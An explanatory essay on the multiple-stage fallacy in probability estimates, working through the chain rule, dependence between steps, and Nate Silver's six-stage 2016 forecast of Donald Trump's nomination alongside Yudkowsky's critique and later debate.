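# The multiple-stage fallacy and neglected dependence between the steps of a probability estimate

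## Multiplying the probabilities of steps: the rule and the ways it is misused

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an outcome by listing in order the steps that lead to it (a chain), giving each step a probability, and multiplying. The term "multiple-stage fallacy" refers to one way of misusing chains, in which the forecaster lists many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and trusts the small product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term in 2016. People have since disagreed about whether it describes an error or discredits a sound method along with its misuse.

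Multiplying six steps at 50% each gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, yet outcomes that need six uncertain steps happen all the time. Someone buying a house has to find one she can afford, have her offer accepted, get a clean survey, and secure a mortgage. The seller's own purchase then has to go through, and nobody can withdraw before the signing. A cautious friend might call each of these six steps a toss-up, but far more than one serious buyer in 64 ends up with a house.

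Events with a probability of 1.6% should happen now and then. As the statistics teacher Peter Bruce points out in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, improbable events occur constantly, so one success does not prove that a low forecast was wrong. The puzzle is why a procedure would assign 1.6% to outcomes that happen much more often than one time in 64.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

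Suppose a commuter rides a bus, then a train, then a tram, and records for 100 mornings which of them ran on time. Each ran on time on 80 mornings, so each step has a marginal probability of 80%, which is its probability with nothing assumed about the others. All three ran on time on 63 mornings, so the joint probability, the probability that all the steps happen, is 63%.

Multiplying the three marginal probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%, which is 12 points too low. The record shows why. Of the 80 mornings with a punctual bus, the train was punctual on 70, or 87.5%. Of those 70 mornings, the tram was punctual on 63, or 90%. These are conditional probabilities: the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. They exceed 80% because snow and roadworks delay everything together, so a punctual bus is evidence of a good morning. Multiplying the conditional probabilities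 gives the right answer:

P(bus and train and tram) = P(bus) × P(train given bus) × P(tram given bus and train) = 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.9 = 0.63.

This identity is the chain rule. Marginal probabilities can replace the conditional ones when the steps are independent. In his gambling treatise *The Doctrine of Chances* (third edition, 1756), De Moivre defined two events as independent when "the happening of one neither forwards nor obstructs the happening of the other". He called events dependent when the occurrence of one alters the probability of the other.

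De Moivre's argument for multiplying probabilities already includes a condition. In his example, a player wins £90 if two events both happen, with probabilities 3/5 and 4/9. Once the first has happened, the player has a 4/9 chance of winning £90, which is worth £40. Before the first event, the player therefore has a 3/5 chance of a position worth £40, which is worth £24. The 4/9 is the probability of the second event given that the first has happened. De Moivre's events were independent, so this was the same as the probability of the second event on its own. A commuter's mornings and the events of a political campaign are not independent, so the two probabilities can differ.

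Dependence can lower the product as well as raise it. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, states the rule for dependent events and illustrates it with three urns, two holding only white balls and one only black, without our knowing which is which. The chance of drawing white from the third urn is 2/3. Once that has happened, the black balls must be in one of the other two, so the chance of drawing white from the second urn drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The joint probability is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, whereas multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give 4/9, which is too high. Neglecting dependence makes an estimate too low only when success at one step makes success at the others more likely. This is the common case in forecasting, since a strong candidate or a competent team tends to do well at several steps, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

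*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyzes multi-step reasoning by language models and derives a guarantee for a process with several stages. If a stage fails with probability at most δ whenever it starts from a correct state, the whole process succeeds with probability at least the product of the stages' (1 − δ) terms, which is at least 1 minus the sum of the δs. Three stages that each fail at most 5% of the time from a correct state therefore all succeed at least 85% of the time. The paper warns that the factors may differ from the success rates of the stages run on their own, because an earlier stage may pass on inputs unlike those in a standalone test.

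### Why the rule cannot fail

The chain rule needs no assumption about how the steps are related. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Write out three steps in full:

P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)].

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only P(A and B and C). This works for any number of steps in any order, provided that no step has probability zero given the ones before it. Changing the order changes the individual factors but not their product, so a forecaster can check an estimate by redoing it in a different order. If the two products differ, at least one factor was wrong.

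A small product is not in itself a sign of a mistake. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace gives the example of a report passed along a chain of twenty witnesses. If each witness relays it accurately with probability 9/10, the report that arrives is true with a probability below 1/8. He compares this to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass, and complains that historians give the effect too little attention. The calculation is right as long as 9/10 is the probability that a witness relays the report accurately given that it reached him accurately.

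When multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps gives a bad forecast, the probabilities were wrong or the forecaster misunderstood what their product measures.

Without information on how the steps depend on each other, their marginal probabilities only limit the joint probability to a range. It can be no higher than the smallest marginal, and no lower than the sum of the marginals minus one less than the number of steps, or zero if that is negative. For six steps with marginal probabilities of 50%, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if one coin flip decides whether all six steps happen or none do, and zero if two of the steps exclude each other. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, which is correct if the steps are independent, or if each 50% is the forecaster's probability for that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. A forecaster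 who estimates each step in isolation has not established either condition.

The other possible fault concerns the meaning of the answer. Suppose the commuter cares about a nine o'clock meeting. When all three vehicles are punctual she gets there, which accounts for 63 mornings. On 20 of the remaining 37 she takes a taxi or a colleague picks her up, and she makes the meeting anyway. She is on time on 83 mornings out of 100. The 63% was a correct answer to the question of how often all the listed steps happen, and a poor answer to the question of how often she is on time. In general, if the steps together guarantee the outcome,

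P(outcome) = P(all the steps happen) + P(the outcome happens although some step fails).

The last term is the contribution of alternative routes. The product equals the probability of the outcome only when that term is zero, meaning that every step is required. The list can also omit a required step. If the commuter needs a working lift to reach the meeting and leaves it out, her product will be too high.

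Researchers can sometimes define success in a way that excludes alternative routes to it. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) considers questions that a language model must answer through several linked inferences, and it defines success as getting every intermediate result right, with each following from the one before. The chain rule then gives the probability of success exactly, because a right answer reached through a wrong intermediate result counts as a failure. Forecasters of elections or technologies can seldom do this, because the outcome they care about is already defined and can come about in ways they never listed.

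### Where the name comes from

Before Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, he described a similar worry in an online comment, calling it the "unpacking fallacy" or "conjunction fallacy fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Yudkowsky was concerned about people who had learned to avoid this mistake and overcorrected. They could take any event, even one that had already happened, pick a single path to it, break the path into a long series of conditions, and make the event look wildly improbable.

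The name "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from a 2016 Facebook post responding to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver had given Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he had to pass six stages, each with a probability of 50% or less. A version of the post's text also appeared on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped to found. In the definition given in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, people list several stages that must happen on the way to an outcome, assign each a probability, multiply the probabilities, and "end up with a small final answer". The objection to this procedure is that someone who tries hard enough can apply it to almost any proposition, "including things that actually happen".

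The wording of the Facebook post survives in a reply by Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky had singled out as an offender. jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, dated 17 March, reproduces Yudkowsky's points with their original numbering. There are three problems, two of which have a sub-point:

- 1. The forecaster multiplies unconditional probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones.
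- 1a. Even a forecaster who knows this updates too little when only imagining that the earlier steps succeeded.
- 2. The forecaster overlooks alternative routes, so that some of the listed steps are not required.
- 3. People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list drives any product towards zero.
- 3a. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

All of these describe bad inputs except the overlooked routes and the extra steps. Overlooked routes don't affect the inputs, but they make it wrong to read the product as the probability of the outcome. The sceptic's extra steps do no harm under the chain rule. A forecaster who splits a 50% step into two equally likely steps should give each about 71%, which keeps the product at 50%. Extra steps lower the answer only if the forecaster fails to raise the probabilities to match. A preference for middling probabilities leads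 to that failure, so Yudkowsky's last two points describe a single mechanism.

On Facebook, Yudkowsky wrote that overlooked routes did not seem to have played a critical part in Silver's forecast, but the Arbital version uses that forecast as its example of overlooked routes. The Arbital version is also more guarded about the label, with phrases such as a "purported" fallacy and an "alleged" problem, although it quotes Yudkowsky's own verdict that nobody should use this style of reasoning and that it is "a doomed methodology".

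### A method and its misuse under one name

That verdict goes well beyond the five points, which all describe mistakes that a forecaster could in principle avoid while still multiplying stages. The number of stages is harmless if the conditional probabilities are right, but the name suggests that having many stages is the problem. Readers who remember the name and forget the list can end up dismissing any argument that multiplies probabilities, even one that applies the rule correctly.

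Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works (freezing people at death in the hope of later revival) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" because he thought it used unconditional probabilities and left out other routes to revival. Kaufman answered that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps having gone right, and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He seems to be right about the first charge, since a footnote stated explicitly that the probabilities were conditional. But he conceded that it is hard to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened, and he took this as a reason to treat such predictions less seriously.

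The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog later multiplied the probabilities of five stages to argue that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. Anticipating criticism, he acknowledged that people can commit the multiple-stage fallacy, but said that this does not disqualify every estimate made in stages and that his own probabilities were explicitly conditional. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that reasoning in stages is sometimes good. But he argues that stating the condition is not enough, and that the numbers still show a failure to imagine the later stages in a world where the earlier ones had happened.

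Checking the arithmetic cannot settle either dispute. The text usually makes clear whether a forecaster meant the numbers as conditional probabilities, but whether the forecaster adjusted them enough is a matter of judgment. Two people can agree on the multiplication rule, apply it the same way, and still disagree by a factor of ten.

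## Donald Trump's nomination, forecast in six stages

Candidates for the Republican presidential nomination collect delegates state by state. In 2016 a candidate needed 1,237, a majority, to win on the first ballot of the party's convention. If nobody did, most delegates would become free to vote as they liked and the convention would vote again. Donald Trump joined a field that grew to seventeen candidates, and by the end of July 2015 he led the national polls. Even so, Cook Political Report knew of few if any experienced Republican professionals or political reporters who thought he could win.

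Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, also doubted that Trump would win the nomination. In an August 2015 article, he listed Trump's "six stages of doom", which Arbital names as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, which multiplies out to about 2% for all six. Trump was leading the polls, but 2% is about a third of the 6% he would have had if all seventeen candidates had been equally likely to win.

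Silver had reasons to doubt Trump's chances. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, written ten years later, he recalls that populist candidates such as Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich had surged in the polls before the 2012 election and then faded, leaving the nomination to the establishment's choice, Mitt Romney. He also relied on *The Party Decides*, an academic book arguing that party elites tend to get the nominee they want. Darrow (2016), in *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver*, gives two more reasons: heavy news coverage seemed to be inflating Trump's support, and he looked like a factional candidate who would stall at 20% to 30%.

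Each of these reasons affects more than one stage. If party leaders could stop Trump, they might do it during the winnowing or at the convention, and if they were too weak to stop him in February, they were probably still too weak in June. The six stages therefore shared much of their uncertainty, and the later 50% estimates should have depended heavily on how the earlier stages went.

### From August to January

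If every stage keeps its 50% probability, the forecast doubles each time Trump passes one: 3% after the first, 6% after the second, 12.5% after the third, and 25% after the fourth. Silver's forecast rose faster. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces his own list of the figures: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December, and 12% to 13% in early January. Iowa did not vote until 1 February, so by early January Trump could have passed two stages at most, which would put the forecast at 6% under the original numbers. To reach 12% or 13% with four stages left, Silver would have had to give each a probability of roughly 60%.

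Bettors still rated Trump's chances higher than Silver did. In November, when Silver said 6%, the prediction markets that GeekWire cites had Trump in the low 20s, though they favoured Marco Rubio, a senator from Florida, at 45%. Trump became the favourite on the Betfair exchange on 13 January, according to SBC News (2016), after trading at odds of 339 to 1 the previous February. In December, Silver had added a note to his article that "the most difficult hurdles" were still ahead of Trump, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

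### The gap in March 2016

Trump lost Iowa to Senator Ted Cruz but led after the early states, and Rubio left the race on 15 March. In a post public by 17 March, Yudkowsky counted four stages as passed. Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of nomination. Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, stood at 74%. Arbital's later version of the post gives the market figure as 75% and dates it to late March.

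This comparison tests the step probabilities better than Trump's eventual victory does, because his victory is compatible with an August 2015 forecast of 2%, 12% or 60%. The six-stage forecast implied that if Trump had got through the first four stages by March 2016, he would have at most one chance in four of getting through the rest. Once he had got through them, that figure could be compared directly with other current forecasts of the same event. Yudkowsky made the comparison four months before the convention, and it would have counted against the 50% estimates for the later stages even if Trump had gone on to lose.

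If Silver's first four 50% estimates were right and only the last two were wrong, replacing those two with the market's 74% gives 0.0625 × 0.74, or just under 5%. That is about three times the original figure but still unlikely, which fits Yudkowsky's concession that a low prior "might not have been crazy".

But the test is imperfect, because the August conditional probability should be an average over all the ways Trump might have passed four stages, including ones where he barely passed. The March price reflected the way he did pass them, with a divided opposition and a large lead in delegates. So a forecaster in August could reasonably have given a number somewhat below 74%.

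Market prices are also an unreliable benchmark. In a live interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on the Supreme Court*, Silver described political markets as neither very liquid nor necessarily very sophisticated. On PredictIt, a market run by a New Zealand university, Trump's price fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April, as Athavaley (2016) reported for Reuters in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. Betfair's price on the same day was 12 points higher, at 56%, a figure that Political Wire (2016) takes from Silver. Still, even the lowest of these prices is well above 25%.

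### Whether the sixth stage was a stage

The 25% also depends on a possibly wrong reading of the last two stages. Yudkowsky split the market's 74% into something like a 90% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Arbital's version has 80% and 90%. Market prices from the same week suggest a different split. *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday’s primaries* (Rothschild, 2016) reports that after the votes of 15 March, PredictWise, Rothschild's site that combines several markets, had Trump at 80%, made up of a 64% chance of winning on the first ballot and a 16% chance of winning at a contested convention.

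Later prices can be split the same way. Good Authority's *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016) covers the days around Trump's loss in that state, and HuffPost (2016) has the figures for 17 April. Only Trump had a realistic chance of winning on the first ballot, so for Betfair and PredictIt his chance of doing so is the chance that one ballot would be enough. The last column is calculated, except for the 30% after Wisconsin, which comes directly from Good Authority and is based on slightly different totals.

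| Market and date | Trump wins the nomination | Trump wins on the first ballot | Trump wins if there are more ballots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PredictWise, after 15 March | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Betfair, 1 April | 56% | 37% | 30% |
| PredictIt, 1 April | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| PredictWise, after Wisconsin | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| PredictWise, 17 April | 62% | 50% | 24% |

If passing the fifth stage meant winning a majority of delegates, Trump would then have all but secured the nomination, and the sixth stage, a convention fight, would have mattered only if he failed the fifth. In that case, the two probabilities should not have been multiplied. With Silver's 50% for each, Trump's chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, almost exactly the market price. On this reading, the whole gap with the market price comes from treating a second way to win as an extra obstacle.

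If the fifth stage instead meant only arriving at the convention with the most delegates, then the sixth stage was required and multiplying was correct. The 50% estimates were much too low, however, because by mid-March Trump was very likely to arrive in the lead. This reading is closer to Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver pictured the later stages without updating on Trump's success in the earlier ones.

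We can't tell from the names of the stages which reading is right. But Yudkowsky's remark that overlooked routes played no critical role in Silver's forecast seems hasty, because a contested convention accounted for 16 of the market's 80 points. Silver was sceptical of that route. He told a conference on 12 March that there was "a fairly good chance" Trump would fall short of a majority, and that many of the delegates free to switch on later ballots were not Trump fans. In April he complained that Betfair's prices "don't make a lot of sense", because they implied a 56% chance that Trump would be nominated and a 63% chance of several ballots, which required Trump to do well on the later ballots.

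### Silver's retrospective

Trump's last rivals withdrew in early May, and on 18 May Silver published a long account of what had gone wrong. Grindley, in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, quotes its main admission: "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake". FiveThirtyEight's early figures for Trump were "subjective odds", which Silver described as educated guesses, whereas nearly all its other forecasts came from statistical models. He compared his staff to pundits who attach numbers to their opinions, and admitted that, like a typical pundit, he had changed his mind too slowly as evidence came in.

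Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports Silver's explanation that there was no model because the modern nominating process only goes back to 1972 and the records are patchy. Morris infers that a model fitted to so little history might not have done much better.

Business Insider lists five lessons Silver drew. First, the early forecasts were not based on a model. Second, one nomination is a single event, which makes a probabilistic forecast hard to judge. Third, history made Trump an underdog, but the sample was probably too small to justify such a low probability. Fourth, the result may favour models that use only polls over those that add "fundamentals" such as endorsements. Fifth, people might overcorrect in hindsight. Silver still concluded that the early forecasts had been overconfident, and he connected this to the 2012 campaign,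 when he had criticized experts for writing off Herman Cain too confidently, only for Cain to drop out a month later. Silver thought he had over-learned the lesson.

Silver does not mention multiplying stages in any of the five lessons. He attributed his error to the lack of a model, whereas his critics faulted the informal model he did use. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, complained that July that he had blamed politics and the difficulty of the analysis without explaining why his model was "essentially flawed".

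In a passage quoted at the top of the MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15%, where a model or more rigorous thought might have led him, "would have been entirely appropriate". If the market's combined 74% is about right for the last two stages, a total of 10% to 15% requires a probability of about 61% to 67% for each of the first four. Raising those four factors from 50% to the low or middle 60s and correcting the last two would therefore have been enough to produce a forecast Silver was willing to defend.

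### Wang's objection

Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who runs the poll-based election forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, agreed that working without a model was a real mistake but did not accept the new number. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) argued that choosing a prior probability is partly a matter of taste, so a figure like "10-12%" looks rigorous but is not. He suspected that Silver had picked a number high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and doubted that Silver would have published a revision if Trump had lost.

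The 10% to 12% depended on the choice of prior, which supports Wang's point about taste. According to a reader's summary in the comments under Wang's post, Silver had counted six or eight earlier candidates comparable to Trump, all of whom lost, and started from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under that prior, the probability of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which gives 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight. The same reader pointed out that with about sixteen candidates in the race, a prior averaging 1/16 would have been just as defensible. With the same data, one such prior gives 1/(n + 16), or a little over 4%, which is within the range of Silver's figures for the autumn of 2015.

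Wang preferred to start from the polls, which he thought had been "quite clear". Earlier that month, in *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) had described FiveThirtyEight walking back the six stages "gradually and grudgingly", and suspected motivated reasoning by people who disliked Trump. He thought it became possible to recognize Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016, and that Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable by early February.

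He seems to be right that Silver gave the polls too little weight, and the November markets support this. The claim of near-inevitability is harder to accept. In early April, betting markets still gave Trump about even odds, and Silver still maintains that a contested convention was plausible as late as April or May. Wang had also underestimated Trump. At the New Year he acknowledged on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he had been too pessimistic about Trump's chances in July, misled by how many people disliked Trump.

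### How much one nomination can prove

Trump's win is some evidence against the 2% forecast. A 12% forecast gave the result six times the probability, and on that ground alone deserves more credit. But by the same reasoning, whoever was certain of Trump in August 2015 deserves the most credit, and that person may simply have been reckless. It takes many long shots to distinguish a forecaster whose 2% is sound from one who should be saying 12%. Among twenty unrelated long shots, the first forecaster would have a less than even chance of seeing any win, while the second would see two or three on average. Presidential nominations happen only every four years, so they supply such cases slowly.

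The result is even less informative about the individual stages. Trump received 1,725 votes in the official convention roll call (Election Graphs, 2016), and there was no second ballot. Because there was no convention fight, Silver's 50% for the endgame remains untested. Judging by the prices for later ballots in the table, it may have been too high.

The case against the forecast rests mainly on the March comparison, which is good evidence that a 25% chance for the last two stages was too low. The comparison is weaker evidence for the cause, since either a failure to update or a misplaced sixth stage could have produced the low figure. Kaufman objected at the time that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, and that judging the method of forecasting in stages would take many more.

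## Failing to update on the success of earlier steps

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of Silver's forecast is consistent with two errors. One is neglected dependence, which means treating the steps as unrelated and multiplying their marginal probabilities. The other is under-updating, which means trying to assume that the earlier steps succeeded but raising the later probabilities too little. Arbital grants that Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, so if he made either error, it was more likely under-updating.

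### What the marginal probabilities leave open

Statisticians call the limits that marginal probabilities place on a joint probability the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For six toss-ups, the bounds are 0 and 50%. The upper bound holds because the steps cannot all succeed more often than the least likely of them does. For the lower bound, *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) uses Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are the failures of the steps. If six steps each succeed with probability 90%, each fails with probability 10%, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 60%, and the probability that all six succeed is at least 40%.

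The marginals alone cannot narrow the range any further. *Joint Exclusivity* (2026), a paper on dependence between insurance risks, notes that for any given marginals some pattern of dependence reaches the lower bound. For six steps that all have the same marginal probability, the figures are:

| Probability of each step | Lowest possible joint probability | Product (independent steps) | Highest possible joint probability |
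| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |

In a six-step estimate, the correct probability can be 32 times the product if each step is given 50%, but at most 1.3 times the product if each is given 95%. Neglecting dependence can therefore cause much larger errors when the steps are near 50%, which is also when the product is much smaller.

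Dependence between steps can lower the joint probability, as with Laplace's urns, or raise it. In a long chain, some steps may have conditional probabilities above their marginal probabilities and others below. The joint probability exceeds the product of the marginals if the increases outweigh the decreases. A shared factor that makes every step more likely raises the joint probability if the steps are otherwise unconnected.

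A factor that helps one step and hurts another lowers the probability of the later step once the earlier one has succeeded. Suppose a company thinks its new drug is equally likely to be strong or mild. A strong drug has a 90% chance of proving effective and a 30% chance of proving safe, and a mild one has the reverse. The drug then has a 60% chance of passing each test, and multiplying gives a 36% chance of passing both. But the correct figure is 27%, because that is the chance of passing both whether the drug is strong or mild. If the drug proves effective, the company should lower its probability of safety from 60% to 45%.

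### Two possible worlds

In the most extreme form of positive dependence, a single fact determines the outcome of every step. One commenter in online discussions of the fallacy imagines a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. If the three colors are equally likely, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because after one blue bean every later bean is certain to be blue. Treating the draws as independent and multiplying 100 factors of 1/3 gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

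Most forecasts lie somewhere between the jelly beans and a series of separate coin flips. According to Arbital, Silver misjudged which world we would probably be in if Trump had passed four stages. An example with two possible worlds and six steps illustrates this. In the unfavourable world, which has a 90% probability, each step succeeds with probability 0.3. In the favourable world, which has a 10% probability, each step succeeds with probability 0.95. The steps are independent within each world.

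The marginal probability of each step is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 36.5%, and multiplying six of these gives 0.24%. The true joint probability is

0.9 × 0.3⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶ = 0.07% + 7.35% = 7.4%,

which is about 31 times as high. The chain rule gives the same 7.4%, provided the forecaster revises the probability of the favourable world after each success:

| Step | Probability of the favourable world before the step | Probability of the step, given the earlier ones | Probability that all steps so far succeed |
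| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 47% | 17% |
| 3 | 53% | 64% | 11% |
| 4 | 78% | 81% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 7.4% |

A step succeeds with probability 0.95 in the favourable world and 0.3 in the unfavourable one, so each success multiplies the odds on the favourable world by about 3.2. Four successes multiply them by about 100, from 1:9 to about 11:1. The probability that the last two steps both succeed is then 84%, whereas multiplying their marginal probabilities gives 13%.

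Nearly all of the 7.4% comes from the favourable world, so the forecast hangs on the 10% probability of that world, a number that appears nowhere in the list of steps. If it were 1%, the answer would be 0.8%, and if it were 20%, the answer would be about 15%. A forecaster can work carefully through six separate steps and never ask the question that decides the answer. (With several shared factors, adding up the worlds by hand becomes impractical and simulation takes over.)

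In the same example, suppose a forecaster raises each probability only halfway from 36.5% to its correct conditional value. Her figures for the six steps are 37%, 42%, 50%, 59%, 63% and 65%. They rise steadily, so she seems to have taken the earlier successes seriously, but their product is 1.8%, about a quarter of the right answer.

### An unknown success rate

Two worlds are an artificial choice, but the calculation also works for a continuous range of them. Suppose that all six steps succeed at the same unknown rate, and start from the uniform prior that Silver apparently applied to Trump's predecessors. Under that prior, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another success after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If every step succeeds, the conditional probabilities are

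1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7,

where each denominator cancels the next numerator. The marginal probability of every step is still 1/2, so multiplying the marginals would give 1/64. After four successes, the last two have a joint probability of 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, or 71%, against the 25% that Silver's figures implied.

This is very close to the market's 74% in March 2016, but I would not count the match as evidence for anything, including Yudkowsky's argument.

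The uniform prior is only one of many that make each step 50% likely, and nothing suggests that surviving early scrutiny and winning a convention fight are repeated trials of one kind. Someone who began with the uniform prior and had already watched four successes and four failures would also give the next step a 50% chance, but would be much surer that the true rate is near a half. That person would give six further successes in a row a probability of 4.2% and, after seeing four of them, would give the last two a probability of 43%. Someone certain that the rate is exactly a half would give 1/64 and 25%. All three forecasters give each step the same marginal probability and differ only in how unsure they are about the rate. The example doesn't show how unsure a forecaster should have been about Trump.

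### Why imagined successes move people too little

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky offered a tentative explanation for under-updating: "Some sort of reverse hindsight bias or something?" Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an outcome was predictable all along once they know it. In the reverse case, people considering an unlikely outcome would fail to foresee how much its occurrence would change their minds.

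A commenter under a repost of the essay considered how this might affect Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which has about thirty steps. Kaufman's numbers implied roughly a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. The commenter argued that if this happened, there should be some explanation other than luck, perhaps that cryonics had become big and successful. Someone would then also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, and nine of the ten ways for revival to fail would become less likely. The commenter doubted that Kaufman had adjusted every step this way, but thought the mistake was hard to avoid and did not conclude that his estimate was badly wrong.

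The cryonics case suggests how forecasters could come to under-update. When asked to suppose that an unlikely step succeeded, a forecaster may imagine the smallest change that would allow it, such as a lucky break, which wouldn't affect the later steps. But an actual success is better evidence for conditions that would have made it likely than for a lucky break, and those conditions often affect the later steps too.

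### Surprises as evidence for a rival's model

In the June 2023 LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy*, aront attributes the fallacy mostly to under-updating and thinks that people overstate the importance of alternative routes. aront is about 75% confident in the post's main claims, but admits to having seen no good evidence that multiplying a chain of steps gives low answers in practice.

Part of the argument is that a forecaster's answers to different steps often come from the same few broad assumptions. In forecasts about AI, for example, someone who expects change in sudden jumps will tend to think both that advanced systems will be hard to make safe and that they could take over quickly. When such a forecaster supposes that one step turned out differently than expected, they can easily change their answer to that step without revising the broad assumption.

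Forecasters usually break a claim into steps because somebody else believes it and they don't. If the early steps then go the other person's way, that is evidence against the forecaster's model and for the rival model that predicted them. aront compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasoning about each company was entirely separate. The losses are a reason to defer to the market, though they haven't taught the trader how to value Boeing. People find it much easier to defer to a model they can't see inside than to reason the way it does.

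The two-world arithmetic also applies when the worlds are two people's models. Suppose a forecaster expects each step to succeed with probability 0.3, a rival expects 0.95, and the forecaster gives the rival a 10% chance of being right. After four successes, she should be 92% confident that the rival's model is right and give the fifth step a 90% chance of success, even if she doesn't understand why the rival is right.

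But early successes lend credibility to everyone who expected them, including people who share the forecaster's doubts about the later steps. For example, Trump's early wins also supported the view that he would lead throughout the primaries and then lose at a contested convention. Conditioning on early successes raises the later probabilities only to the extent that the models that predicted those successes well also assign high probabilities to the later steps.

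aront backs the argument with a mathematical result about logical inductors. These are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and keep revising those probabilities. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the construction as a prediction market on logical statements, adjusted so that even unprovable statements can have a probability above zero.

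Suppose a fast procedure outputs an endless series of statements, all consistent with the accepted axioms. The statements may be logically independent, so that proving one does nothing to prove the next. According to aront, the inductor's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, still approaches 1, whatever probabilities it gave the statements on their own.

The proof combines two theorems. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that a logical inductor conditioned on extra statements is itself a logical inductor for the theory with those statements added as axioms. The other theorem is that a logical inductor learns to trust a series of provable statements if a fast procedure generates them. Once the procedure's statements are axioms, they are trivially provable, so the conditioned inductor learns to trust them without any insight into how the procedure works,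 which aront finds remarkable.

The uniform prior behaves similarly, since 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also approach 1. The theorem reaches the same limit without assuming that the statements share a success rate. But it applies only in the limit of an endless series and does not determine how much trust is due after four or six statements. A forecaster who wants a number still has to decide how much credence to give the rival at the start.

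### Experiments on learning and supposing

If Yudkowsky's conjecture is right, people should respond less to supposing a fact than to learning it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this on Princeton undergraduates with questions about the 1992 US presidential election. One group of twenty watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. A second group of twenty answered the same questions while only supposing the first result. A third group had no information about the first state.

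The average answers were 64% for the students who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it, and 51% for those with no information. Supposing the result had no detectable effect. The two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs, so on average the students who learned the result answered slightly too high and those who supposed it answered too low. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who suppose a fact may have a "deficit of imagination" and be unable to simulate what it would be like to believe it.

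The design also removes a complication in the March 2016 comparison, because the students saw only whether Clinton had won or lost the state, not how.

Two more experiments by the same team used decks of cards marked with an animal and a colour. The students saw every card briefly, then estimated the probability that a drawn card had one feature after learning, or supposing, that it had the other. The two groups gave nearly the same answers on average, but the students who supposed were further from the correct figure (16 points against 9 in one experiment, 21 against 13 in the other).

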